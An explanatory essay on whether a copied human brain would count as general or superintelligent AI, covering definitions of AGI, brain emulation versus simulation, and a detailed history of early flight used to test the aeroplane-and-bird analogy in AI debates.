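# Would an artificial copy of the human brain be a general intelligence or a superintelligence? The question and the aeroplane-and-bird analogy

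## The question and the terms it uses

The debate over artificial copies of the human brain concerns what such a copy could do, what researchers would need to know to make one, and whether building a generally intelligent machine requires one. Outside the specialist literature, people usually reduce this debate to two short arguments. One is that we cannot build a mind until we understand the brain. The usual reply is that aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and engineers got heavy machines to fly without first building an artificial bird.

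People tend to trade these two as if one were the denial of the other. They don't line up that neatly, because between them they run together three separate claims:

- **Claim A.** A faithful replica of a human brain would be an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and perhaps an artificial superintelligence (ASI).
- **Claim B.** Researchers must understand the brain before they can copy it.
- **Claim C.** Engineers can produce general intelligence without copying a brain, by building AI from whatever methods work (engineered AI, for short).

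The first everyday argument, in its usual form, depends on B and the denial of C. If copying requires understanding, and copying is the only way to get a mind, then understanding has to come first. Someone could also hold that engineers need the brain's principles even to design something quite unlike a brain, but that is a separate claim about where good designs come from. The aeroplane reply supports C by analogy. It has no bearing on whether an artificial bird would fly or how much ornithology a person would need to build one.

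Suppose one laboratory copies a human brain cell by cell while a rival designs a thinking machine from scratch. Only A is true if the first laboratory succeeds by scanning alone, with no theory of how the brain works, and its copy can learn any job a person can, while the rival's machines never get past narrow skills. Only B is true if the first laboratory needs a full theory of the brain to make an accurate copy, the copy can do very little because it lacks a body and a childhood, and the rival fails as before. Only C is true if scanning alone produces an accurate copy that is just as helpless, while the rival's machine, which is nothing like a brain, masters everything people do. As long as these outcomes are coherent, even if they are not equally likely, evidence for one claim is not automatically evidence for another.

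### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a cell that receives signals, mostly from other neurons, and passes signals on. Most neurons in the human brain send signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a thousandth of a second and travel along a thin fibre called an axon. A synapse is a junction through which one neuron affects another. At a typical synapse, the arriving spike releases a chemical that makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire its own spike.

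The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, compared with roughly 70 million in a mouse and 140,000 in a fruit fly, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons's essay on what a human-scale copy would take. Synapses are harder to count. Schons describes one large computer model that allowed an average of 600 synapses per neuron and puts the true number at five to ten times that, or roughly 260 to 520 trillion synapses in one brain. More cautious estimates still exceed 100 trillion.

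Neurons and synapses also change with experience, and the lasting changes are called plasticity. A synapse can grow stronger or weaker depending on its recent spikes, and over longer periods neurons form new connections and lose old ones. Learning and memory depend on plasticity. A copy that froze every synapse as it was when scanned might know what the original person knew, but it could not form lasting memories the way a brain does.

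A connectome is a map of a nervous system's neurons and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice under an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a survey of the field, note that complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as worms and flies. They also stress how much a connectome leaves out. Electron microscopy captures very little about the molecules that determine how strong a synapse is or how readily a neuron fires, so researchers can't run a connectome as a simulation until they take those values from recordings of living brains or infer them.

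### General intelligence and superintelligence

An AGI is a machine that can do the full range of intellectual tasks people can do, about as well as they can. An ASI is a machine that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all intellectual tasks. Both definitions are mainstream, but neither has an agreed wording, and some of the disagreements affect whether claim A is true.

Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could take over wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the term independently in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. This history comes from *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing AI systems against people. Gubrud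 compared the machinery itself with a brain. Most later definitions are based only on performance, and Burnell and colleagues say explicitly that their scheme concerns what a system can accomplish, not how. If AGI had to work like a brain by definition, that definition alone would make claim C close to false.

Definitions differ first in breadth. Legg and Marcus Hutter devised one of the broadest, a score that averages an agent's performance over every computable task and gives simpler tasks more weight. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses that score as loose theoretical grounding. OpenAI's definition is much more commercial: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Most researchers choose a breadth between these two, the range of things human minds do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides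 that range into ten equally weighted abilities taken from the theory behind modern intelligence tests, including reasoning, working memory and the long-term storage of new memories. Burnell and colleagues also list ten, but with separate entries for social cognition and for metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking.

A minority thinks that "general" is the wrong word for anything human. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that evolution made people good at a limited set of tasks and blind to the rest. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history but plays poorly compared with a program that is not especially hard to write. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) also separates human-level AI from AGI because humans are not general intelligences. If this is right,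 claim A fails on wording alone, because a perfect copy of a human brain would be exactly as intelligent as a human and still not general. Defining AGI by the range of human abilities avoids this result, and that definition seems sensible when the subject is a copied human.

The second difference is the level of performance required. For Genewein and colleagues, an AGI performs like the median human on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues require the level of a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises an earlier Google DeepMind scheme, "Levels of AGI", which sets grades at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults across most tasks, and a higher grade for systems that outperform everyone. The choice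 of level matters for brain copies because a brain belongs to one person, and no individual is expert at everything. A copy of an ordinary, well-schooled adult might pass at the median but fall far short of the 90th percentile on most tasks.

Definitions of superintelligence vary even more. Hendrycks and colleagues follow the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar. Their ASI must reliably outperform a well-coordinated group of tens of thousands of experts who work on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They exclude systems that are superhuman in only one domain, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The American legislators Sanders and Casar set a far lower bar in *The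 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from September 2026. They count as superintelligent any AI system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A machine only as capable as a person would qualify, so an accurate brain copy might be an illegal superintelligence under the bill.

Researchers also differ on whether to count physical abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. Burnell and colleagues include motor control, of a body or a robot, as one of the ways a system produces output. Goldfeder and colleagues object that the term "cognitive tasks" seems to leave out locomotion, and they cite Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine must walk into a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Physical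 AI* (2026) goes furthest and describes a "Physical AGI" whose breadth is its ability to cope with unfamiliar objects, tools, scenes and bodies. A brain copy without real or virtual eyes or hands would fail the coffee test however well it could think.

### Replica, emulation and simulation

A brain replica is any artificial system that copies a brain's structure and how it works. The term covers a program on an ordinary computer, a chip with physical artificial neurons, and in principle a cell-for-cell duplicate. Most of the literature is about software, where the important distinction is between emulation and simulation.

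The distinction between simulation and emulation goes back to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They borrowed "emulation" from computing, where it means that one machine reproduces the low-level functions of another. A program that runs old console games on a laptop is an emulator. Zanichelli and colleagues make the distinction more precise. On their definition, a simulation only has to give the outputs that the real system would give from the same starting point and with the same inputs, "without necessarily reproducing the internal causal dynamics that produced them". An emulation matches the outputs because it reproduces the brain's internal chain of cause and effect "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

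Sandberg and Bostrom also give the idea a mathematical form. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, let I be its input, and let f be the rule that carries one state into the next:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second rule, g, turns states into outputs: O(t) = g(x(t)). The model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This standard may be too strict, because Sandberg and Bostrom think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics, in which tiny initial differences grow until two runs diverge completely. They therefore suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present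 in the brain. The copy may then diverge from the original, but only in ways that the original could also have behaved.

Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but the diary holds far less information than is needed to determine the state of the writer's brain. If a friend asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent a plausible story. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

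"Brain simulation" also has a looser everyday sense, which causes the most confusion in headlines. Neuroscientists use it for computer models that reproduce some features of brain activity, such as its rhythms or typical firing rates, without claiming that the models do what the brain does. Such a model can have as many neurons as a human brain and still not be an emulation of one.

In the phrase "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", the level is the scale at which someone copies the brain. It can range from whole regions, through networks of spiking neurons, down to single molecules, and nobody yet knows which level is enough. Zanichelli and colleagues set minimum requirements for what they call a minimal brain emulation. These include requirements for the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types, plasticity and timing. They reserve "whole brain" for models that include at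 least 90% of the neurons. A model can meet the minimum requirements and still be a poor copy, because faithfulness is a separate, quantitative measure of how well the model's predictions match the living original. Claim A is about faithful replicas, so the failures of a crude one provide little evidence about it.

### Two kinds of understanding

Claim B depends on what "understand" means, and it can mean at least two things. Component understanding is knowing how each kind of neuron and synapse turns inputs into outputs. System understanding is knowing what the brain's circuits compute and why this produces intelligent behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom make much the same distinction. They regard how a piece of cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) is organised and responds to signals as a logically separate question from why it is organised that way.

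A programmer can write a console emulator with component understanding but without system understanding. The programmer has to know what every instruction of the console's processor does, but can know nothing about how a particular game decides where its monsters go, and the monsters will still turn up in the right places. Much of the dispute about claim B is over whether brains are like consoles in this respect. Sandberg and Bostrom list sufficient knowledge of the components among the assumptions of their plan, so they accept B for component understanding. They disagree with the everyday argument about system understanding, because they think copying requires some of it but far less than a full theory.

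Zanichelli and colleagues write that to emulate a brain "researchers must first understand its neural dynamics". Although this reads like an endorsement of the strong form of B, the work they describe is mostly measurement: recording which neurons fire, when, and how the others respond when an experimenter switches some on or off. A research team could do all of that, and set every parameter in its model correctly, without being able to explain why the brain it had measured was intelligent.

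## How people learned to fly, and what they took from birds

Most of the people who contributed to the aeroplane watched birds closely, and some of what they took from birds worked. They did give up flapping, long before anyone could explain how flapping flight works. The aeroplane reply therefore rests on a story that is only partly true, that inventors failed while they copied birds and succeeded once they stopped.

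### From flapping wings to Cayley's fixed wing

Leonardo da Vinci's notebooks from the 15th and 16th centuries contain sketches of birds and bats beside designs for ornithopters, machines that fly by flapping their wings. In most of these designs the pilot's muscles moved the wings. According to *Lessons from natural flight for aviation* (Harvey, de Croon and colleagues, 2023), a review of what engineers have learned from flying animals, Leonardo's ornithopters could not have flown and he probably never built them. Nobody flew a human-powered ornithopter straight and level until 2010. That aircraft, the Snowbird, had a 32-metre wingspan, and Harvey and colleagues suspect that birds inspired only its name.

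Muscle was one obstacle to people flying by flapping wings. George Cayley, a Yorkshire baronet, calculated that the breast muscles account for more than two-thirds of a bird's muscular strength, whereas the muscles a person could use to flap wings make up perhaps a tenth of the body. Size was another obstacle, because the loads on a flapping mechanism grow with wingspan until flapping becomes impractical, as Harvey and colleagues explain.

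Cayley got round both by noticing that a flapping wing holds the bird up and also pushes it forward. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Sir George Cayley*, he was the first to explain lift and thrust in engineering terms. *On Aerial Navigation* (Cayley, 1809) starts from the observation that large birds at full speed can hold their wings out and skim along without beating them. Air that meets a slightly tilted wing pushes it mostly up and a little back. If something else supplies enough forward push to cancel the backward part, the wing does not need to flap.

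Cayley considered a sail of 200 square feet, tilted six degrees to its path and carrying a total weight of 200 pounds at 35 feet per second. The backward force on the sail is the weight times the tangent of six degrees, or about 21 pounds, so a steady pull of that size would keep the machine in the air, ignoring the drag of its other parts. He based the speed on rooks, which, like the machine, have roughly one square foot of wing for each pound of weight. He had timed them skimming at about 34.5 feet per second.

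Ackroyd (2011), in *Sir George Cayley*, dates the idea of the fixed-wing aeroplane to 1799 and Cayley's first measurement of a wing's lift to 1804, the year he also flew a model glider. Cayley had separated lift from thrust, but he still thought flapping could provide thrust, as it does for birds. He proposed flappers to drive the airships he designed in 1816 and 1817, with propellers as an alternative.

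### Lilienthal and the curved wing

Of the pioneers who got into the air, the German engineer Otto Lilienthal followed birds most closely. He and his brother Gustav studied storks, and in 1889 he published a book on bird flight as the basis of aviation. According to Harvey and colleagues, that book contains the first written equation for the lift coefficient, the number that expresses how well a wing shape lifts.

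Lilienthal's main discovery was that an arched surface, like a bird's wing, gives more lift for less drag than a flat plate. Air presses on a flat plate at right angles to it, so at a given tilt the plate's drag is a fixed proportion of its lift. On an arched surface the force leans forward of the right angle. Other investigators doubted this, but Wilbur Wright (1901) reported a test of it in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, a lecture to American engineers. He and his brother Orville had flown an unloaded glider as a kite, tilted at 13 degrees, and measured its backward pull. If the force had been at right angles to the wing, the pull would have been just over 24 pounds. The scales read about 23, including the drag of the frame and wires. This confirmed the forward lean, although the Wrights' values for it differed from Lilienthal's.

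Lilienthal also made about two thousand glides, a few of them longer than 1,000 feet, and balanced by swinging his body. Wright calculated that this practice added up to about five hours in five years. Lilienthal died after a crash in 1896. He had spent some of his later effort on a glider with flapping wings and a small engine, which Harvey and colleagues consider a distraction.

Early builders also drew wrong lessons from birds. The English inventor Horatio Phillips patented arched wing sections in 1884 after studying birds' wings, and builders came to believe that birds' wings were thin and that thin wings were therefore best. Harvey and colleagues correct both beliefs. A bird's wing is thick with bone and muscle near the body, and later tests showed that a thicker section with a rounded front edge can tilt further before it stalls (loses lift because the air no longer follows its surface).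 Builders might have found the better shape sooner if they had measured a real wing.

### What the Wrights took from buzzards

Wilbur Wright told the engineers in 1901 that a flying machine posed three problems: the wings, the power, and balance and steering once in the air. He thought others had partly solved the first two. In the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *The Experiments of 1899*, the historian Tom Crouch quotes Wright's 1912 testimony that the problem of equilibrium "constituted the problem of flight itself". Wright was testifying in a patent suit over his control system, so he had a reason to stress control, but he had said much the same in the 1901 lecture, before he had a patent to defend.

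Lilienthal's method of balancing by shifting his weight could not be scaled up, because a pilot's weight and reach are fixed while the forces that upset a glider grow with the size of its wings and the speed of the wind. The Wrights wanted to use the wind itself to restore balance, by twisting the wings so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and lifted more. In May 1900, Wilbur Wright wrote to the engineer Octave Chanute that a buzzard tipped by a gust twists its wing tips in opposite directions, becomes "an animated windmill" and rolls level again. He said that his own machine would use the same principle.

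Wing twisting is the clearest case of something the Wrights took from birds, though it is less certain than it looks. In Crouch's chronology, Wilbur found a practical way to twist a pair of wings in July 1899, while handling a small cardboard box, and flew a kite that used it about the end of that month. He wrote his letter about buzzards more than nine months later. The letter shows that by then he believed birds balanced by twisting their wings, but not that he learned the method from them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Critical Twist* (1989) quotes Orville's later view that watching birds had taught them nothing original. He compared learning from birds to learning "the secret of magic from a magician", because the observer sees how it is done only after working out the trick.

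The Wrights copied a principle, not a mechanism. Their wings were two cloth-covered planes, one above the other, which wires pulled into a twist. In free flight they met a problem that watching birds had not prepared them for. The wing at the steeper angle met more resistance, slowed down and sank, and the glider turned the wrong way. A fixed vertical fin made this worse, and the brothers gained control only when they used a movable rudder together with the twist. Builders later replaced the twisting too. The French experimenter Robert Esnault-Pelterie feared that it would weaken the wing, so he tried small separate surfaces instead. These became the ailerons that other builders adopted, including the Wrights' rival Glenn Curtiss.

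### The lift equation and a wrong constant

To decide how big the wings should be, the Wrights used an equation already in general use:

L = k S V² C

L is the lift in pounds, S the wing area in square feet and V the airspeed in miles per hour. The constant k, known as Smeaton's coefficient, is the force in pounds on a flat plate of one square foot held at right angles to air moving at one mile per hour. C is the lift coefficient, which depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air.

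The aircraft that flew in December 1903, the Flyer, makes a good example. Wright and Wright, in *The Early History of the Airplane*, put its weight with the pilot at 750 to 800 pounds and its airspeed on the first flight at a little over 45 feet per second, or about 31 miles per hour. A letter from the period, which the Smithsonian Institution reproduces, gives the wing area as 510 square feet. In level flight lift equals weight. With the lower weight, a round 30 miles per hour and k = 0.0033:

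750 = 0.0033 × 510 × 30² × C, so C = 750 ÷ 1,515, or about 0.50

The uncertainty in the inputs makes little difference. At 800 pounds C comes to 0.53, and at 750 pounds and 31 miles per hour it comes to 0.46. (Modern lift coefficients use a different baseline, on which 0.50 becomes about 0.64.)

When the Wrights began, they used 0.005 for k, as Lilienthal had. With that value, the equation predicts that the same wing at the same speed will produce about 1,140 pounds of lift, 50 percent more than it really does. A designer who trusted it would have given a 750-pound machine 340 square feet of wing, which could lift only about 500 pounds at 30 miles per hour.

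The Wright brothers' first two gliders produced less lift than they had calculated. According to the tables of the day, the 1900 glider should have carried a man at an angle of 3 degrees in a wind of 21 miles per hour, but it needed about 20 degrees and a stronger wind. They nearly doubled the wing area for the 1901 glider, which produced barely a third of the calculated lift. In the printed version of his lecture, Wilbur listed the causes he suspected: their wind gauge read nearly 15% too high, the air-pressure coefficient k was at least 20% too large, Lilienthal's figure for a curved wing at 3 degrees was nearly 50% too large, and two wings, one above the other, lifted less than a single wing of the same total area.

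Wilbur Wright settled on a value for k by comparing other people's measurements. His letter to Chanute of 6 October 1901 describes a test in which the brothers mounted a curved surface and a flat plate on a bicycle wheel, fixed the wheel to the front of a bicycle, and rode it to find the angle at which the two balanced. According to Lilienthal's table, they should have balanced at 5 degrees, but they balanced at 18. The curved surface still outperformed the flat one by more than the brothers' glider trials had led them to expect, so Wilbur rechecked the calculations from those trials and traced the discrepancy to k. The American scientist Samuel Langley had measured about two-thirds of the accepted value, and the Weather Bureau and another experimenter had found nearly the same. Wilbur saw no good reason to use a value above 0.0033. NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326.

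If k is lowered to 0.0033, the errors on Wilbur's list account for almost all of the shortfall. The lower k leaves 66% of the calculated lift, allowing for the faulty wind gauge reduces that to about 50%, and correcting Lilienthal's figure reduces it to about 33%.

In 1809 Cayley published measurements showing that a square foot of surface had to move at 23.6 feet per second to meet a pound of resistance. The engineer John Smeaton had put the speed at 21. In the Wrights' units, Cayley's result makes k about 0.0039, which is much nearer the true value, but designers were still using Smeaton's figure ninety years later. The claim, in an extract on the website of the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, that the error in k went "unquestioned for almost 150 years" cannot be right, given both Cayley's work and Langley's.

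The Wrights then built a small wind tunnel and measured nearly 50 model wings at angles from zero to 45 degrees. Wilbur had told Chanute that he was "absolutely certain" that Lilienthal's table was seriously wrong. According to NASA, however, Lilienthal's values were correct for his own short wings with their curved outline, but did not apply to the long, narrow, rectangular wings the Wrights were building.

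### How much theory they had

The Wrights still did not know why a wing lifts. Engineers now explain lift with the circulation theory, which was only just appearing at the time. Martin Kutta published an early version in Germany in 1902, and Nikolai Joukowski gave the general result in Russia in 1906. The theory treats the flow around a wing as a straight stream plus a circulation, written Γ, which measures how much faster the air moves over the top than underneath. The lift on each metre of wing is then ρVΓ, where ρ is the density of the air and V is the speed of the stream. Ludwig Prandtl extended this to wings of finite length during the First World War. The Wrights instead had tables of how much each wing shape would lift at each angle, which were enough for designing wings. This knowledge is close to what component understanding means for a neuron.

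The Wright brothers had hoped to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but found that a century of work on ships' screws had produced only rules of thumb. They had no means of running a long series of trials, so they set out to understand propellers well enough to design one on paper. They treated the propeller as a wing moving in a spiral and argued about it for months, sometimes until each had adopted the other's position. Their first propellers turned 66% of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than those of Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim. Accounts that credit the aeroplane to tinkering rather than theory tend to omit this work.

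The Wrights and everyone else knew much less about birds. In 1901 Wilbur said that nobody definitely knew what held up a soaring bird, though he was almost certain it was rising air. In another letter to Chanute in January 1905, more than a year after the first flights, he was still trying to work out how much power a crow uses, but he could not finish the calculation because he did not know the bird's wingspan. That April, Chanute was still offering a theory of the wing's upstroke.

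Harvey and colleagues describe how slowly scientists came to understand flapping flight. Knoller in 1909 and Betz in 1912 explained how a wing can produce thrust by moving up and down. R. H. J. Brown published high-speed photographs of a flapping pigeon in 1948. In 1973 Torkel Weis-Fogh proposed one of the ways insects get extra lift, and in 1996 Charles Ellington and colleagues identified the vortex along the front edge of the wing that accounts for much of the rest. By then airliners had been crossing oceans for decades. Much of the help went from engineers to biologists, who relied on methods developed for aircraft. Engineers borrowed less from animals than people often suppose. The upturned tips on airliner wings, for example, resemble the spread feathers of a soaring eagle but came almost entirely from aerodynamic theory.

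### What fixed the date of flight

Cayley wrote in 1809 that flight needed only an engine that gave more power for its weight than animal muscle. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo tested this idea with data. His assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected the power and weight of historical engines, and Kokotajlo plotted the ratio over time against that of bird muscle. Engines matched bird muscle at about the time the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo concludes that the aeroplane was invented in that decade because engines had become good enough, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

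The plot has weaknesses, most of which Kokotajlo points out himself. The line for muscle comes from a single species, Nanjajjar could not find figures for many engines, and many of the steam entries use the weight of a whole locomotive. These problems don't seem large enough to overturn the trend, which contemporary evidence also supports. When Chanute introduced Wilbur's lecture in 1901, he said that the lightest steam engine of fifteen years earlier had weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Builders had since got steam engines down to 10 pounds and gas engines to between 12½ and 15. The Wrights' own engine gave 12 horsepower after a minute's running and was designed to weigh no more than 200 pounds, or about 17 pounds per horsepower.

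These figures also show where Cayley went wrong. He estimated that a suitable steam engine, with fuel and water for an hour, would weigh about 163 pounds and deliver one horsepower. The whole Flyer, including its pilot, weighed only about 63 pounds per horsepower. Cayley was right to consider weight per horsepower, but his engine would have been far too heavy. He was confident that flight would come soon, but powered flight took another 94 years.

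Langley's failure is evidence against any stronger claim for engines. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had flown steam-driven models in 1896, and his full-sized machine had an engine of about 52 horsepower, more than four times as powerful as the Wrights' and roughly the same weight. He tried it twice in the last months of 1903. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the wings collapsed both times before the machine was airborne. This shows that a good engine does not make up for weak wings. People often cite the failure as proof that control was what mattered, but although the machine lacked anything like the Wrights' control, it broke up before a pilot could have needed it. Curtiss later got the machine to make a few short flights, but only after he had strengthened the wings, changed their curvature and added a new control system.

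Wilbur made a better case for the importance of control in his lecture. In the 1890s a machine weighing 8,000 pounds, evidently Maxim's, lifted itself off the ground at 30 to 40 miles per hour but came to nothing because nobody could balance or steer it. Wilbur also estimated in 1901 that a 6-horsepower engine weighing 100 pounds could power a man-carrying machine, and said several builders had already made engines that weighed about half as much per horsepower. By his account, suitable engines existed before the Wrights had a glider they could control properly. The Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines* likewise calls control about all three axes "the key innovation".

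The two sides are partly answering different questions. The lack of a light engine explains well why nobody flew in 1850. It explains much less well why Maxim failed in the 1890s and the Wrights succeeded in 1903. That difference came mainly from control, along with sound wings and efficient propellers. Kokotajlo's claim about the decade still holds, because the gap is only about ten years. Waiting for a light engine may even have delayed the work on control. Chanute said that engineers had long avoided the subject because they could see no motor light enough. But a glider needs no motor, as Cayley's had shown a century earlier. Still, this is one invention, and engines and gliding both improved quickly in the fifteen years before it, so we can't cleanly separate their effects.

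### Birds and aeroplanes compared

Aeroplanes have since far surpassed birds in some respects but have not overtaken them in others. Their ranges are fairly close. Airliners fly non-stop from New York to Singapore, about 15,300 kilometres, and in 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit with a satellite tag flew about 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing.

Energy use is harder to compare. The Flyer's 12 horsepower moved 340 kilograms at 13.7 metres per second, using 1.9 kilojoules for each kilogram carried one kilometre. After losses in the propellers, about 1.3 kilojoules did useful work. This is an upper limit, because the Wrights wrote in a January 1904 letter that the Flyer had power to spare in level flight. Wilbur assumed that a crow glides eight metres forward for each metre it drops, which implies that level flight takes at least 1.2 kilojoules of useful work per kilogram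 per kilometre. The two figures are nearly equal, and Wilbur knew of no definite proof that birds did much better. Kokotajlo, however, says that aeroplanes have succeeded without coming anywhere near birds' energy efficiency.

| Measure | Birds | Aeroplanes | Which leads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | A skimming rook: about 24 mph (Cayley). No bird flies at speeds near that of sound | Some fighters fly faster than sound, about 760 mph at sea level (Harvey and colleagues) | Aeroplanes |
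| Load | No living bird that flies weighs as much as an adult person | Hundreds of passengers (Harvey and colleagues) | Aeroplanes |
| Non-stop range | About 13,560 km (bar-tailed godwit) | About 15,300 km (New York to Singapore) | Aeroplanes, narrowly |
| Energy per kilogram-kilometre | Crow: at least 1.2 kJ of useful work, from Wright's assumed glide | 1903 Flyer: at most 1.3 kJ of useful work, from Wright and Wright | Nearly equal in 1903; birds, according to Kokotajlo |
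| Perching | Hawks learn a swoop that keeps the distance flown after the wing stalls to a minimum (Harvey and colleagues) | Still a research problem for autonomous aircraft | Birds |
| Self-repair | Regrow feathers and flesh (Kokotajlo) | Need mechanics and spare parts | Birds |

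## The bird and the aeroplane in arguments about AI, 1960 to today

Paul Armer, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, made an early and careful comparison between AI and aeroplanes in *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines*, a 1960 RAND paper reprinted in the magazine *Datamation* in 1963. Armer treated thinking as a continuum with many dimensions. On this view, a machine can be far ahead of people on one and far behind on another, so "Can machines think?" has no single answer. He then argued that a machine can behave intelligently without being equivalent to a brain, just as an aeroplane can fly without being equivalent to a bird.

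The claim is only that we can't conclude a machine is not intelligent just because it is nothing like a brain. It doesn't imply that anyone will build an intelligent machine.

Armer also sorted researchers into three groups. One worked up from the brain's components, another treated the brain as a black box and tried to match what it does, and the third wanted a general science of intelligence. Their rough counterparts in aviation would be people who study feathers and muscle, people who want a machine that moves as a bird does, and people who want a theory of aerodynamics.

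But Armer also wrote that machines could duplicate the brain's powers "once we understand them", which is close to the everyday argument that understanding has to come first, so both sides can quote him. Much of that argument depends on what has to be understood, because people can understand a power well enough to build it without understanding the animals that have it. The Wrights, for example, knew how much a given wing would lift decades before anyone could explain how an insect stays up.

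### From propellers to feathers

Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency went further in *Time Is* (Campaigne, 1964), a conference talk whose bibliography lists both printings of Armer's paper. He said that the propeller and the internal combustion engine, neither found in nature, had made flight possible, and that the people who developed them cared more about engines than about birds. If intelligence is similar, the decisive part of a thinking machine might be something that studying brains would not reveal, because no brain contains it. Campaigne therefore preferred to start with the machine and find what limits it. He thought psychologists were a long way from working out what human intelligence consists of.

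Maurice Wilkes, a British computer pioneer, was harsher about copying nature. In his Turing Award lecture, *Computers Then and Now* (Wilkes, 1967), he said that engineers who look to animals for ideas "have usually been misled", and gave flapping wings as the example. He was discussing factory assembly machines rather than minds, and he expected these machines to look more like machine tools than like fingers and thumbs. "Usually" is also too strong for aviation, given what Lilienthal learned from storks.

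In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the first chapter of his book on vision, the neuroscientist David Marr (1982) concludes that studying only neurons cannot explain perception, just as studying only feathers cannot explain flight. Feathers make sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics. Marr's own 1969 theory of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, described it as a memory for motor skills in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells can learn more than 200 patterns. He came to find this theory disappointing even if it was true, because it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm.

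Marr proposed that a full understanding of any information-processing device needs three levels of explanation, and he used a supermarket cash register as the example:

- **Computational theory.** This level covers what the device computes and why. The register adds, because addition is the operation that fits our ideas of fair billing. Buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, splitting them into two piles leaves the total unchanged, and returning an item cancels its price. These four conditions correspond to mathematical rules that define addition.
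- **Representation and algorithm.** This is how the device does it. The register might use ordinary decimal digits, add the rightmost column first and carry.
- **Physical implementation.** The same algorithm can run on wheels, on transistors or in a child's head. Marr mentions a machine made of wooden Tinkertoys that plays noughts and crosses.

The levels are only loosely linked, which gives Armer's point a firmer basis. If what a brain computes is separable from how its cells compute it, a machine built from other parts could compute the same thing. Marr used this to answer the common objection that brains work in parallel while computers do one thing at a time. That is a difference between algorithms, and a programmer can rewrite any parallel process as a serial one. But he accepted that materials affect which methods are practical. Nerve fibres grow in three dimensions, so a brain can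 have thousands of connections per cell, whereas the computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates.

Marr thought that the top level mattered most and that AI researchers had neglected it, too often mistaking a program that performed a task for a theory of the task. That is a fair complaint about science, but as advice to engineers it fits the history of flight less well, since the Wrights flew with tables of lift and no theory of why wings lift. Marr's point also does not count against copying. An exact copy of an IBM computer's transistors would still run the fast Fourier transform, a standard method of splitting a signal into frequencies, even if nobody could understand the transform from those transistors, as Marr says in the closing chapter of *Vision* (Marr, 1982).

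### A Turing test for flight

The fullest version of the analogy appeared in 1995 in Hayes and Ford's *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, which used it to attack the best-known goal in AI, passing Alan Turing's test. In the usual version of the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Hayes and Ford imagined the same test for aircraft, which a machine would pass if nobody could distinguish it from a bird by watching it fly. Aeroplanes would fail, and airlines would have no reason to want one that passed. Hayes and Ford also mentioned a winner of the Loebner competition, an annual Turing test, that sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and corrected it at human speed. They thought such tricks were like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane.

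Hayes and Ford thought it made sense for the early inventors to copy birds as much as possible when nobody knew how birds flew, if only to find out which parts mattered. But they held that progress came when inventors stopped imitating birds and pursued clear goals, such as lift and stability, by any means available.

The history is more complicated. They say that nobody discovered the aerofoil, the curved section of a wing, in nature, because real wings are too complex to suggest it, but Phillips and Lilienthal both arrived at arched wings after studying birds. They also count Lilienthal's gliders among the imitations, although the Wrights began with his tables. The Wrights gave up the aim of resembling a bird but kept whatever they found useful in the work of people who had pursued it.

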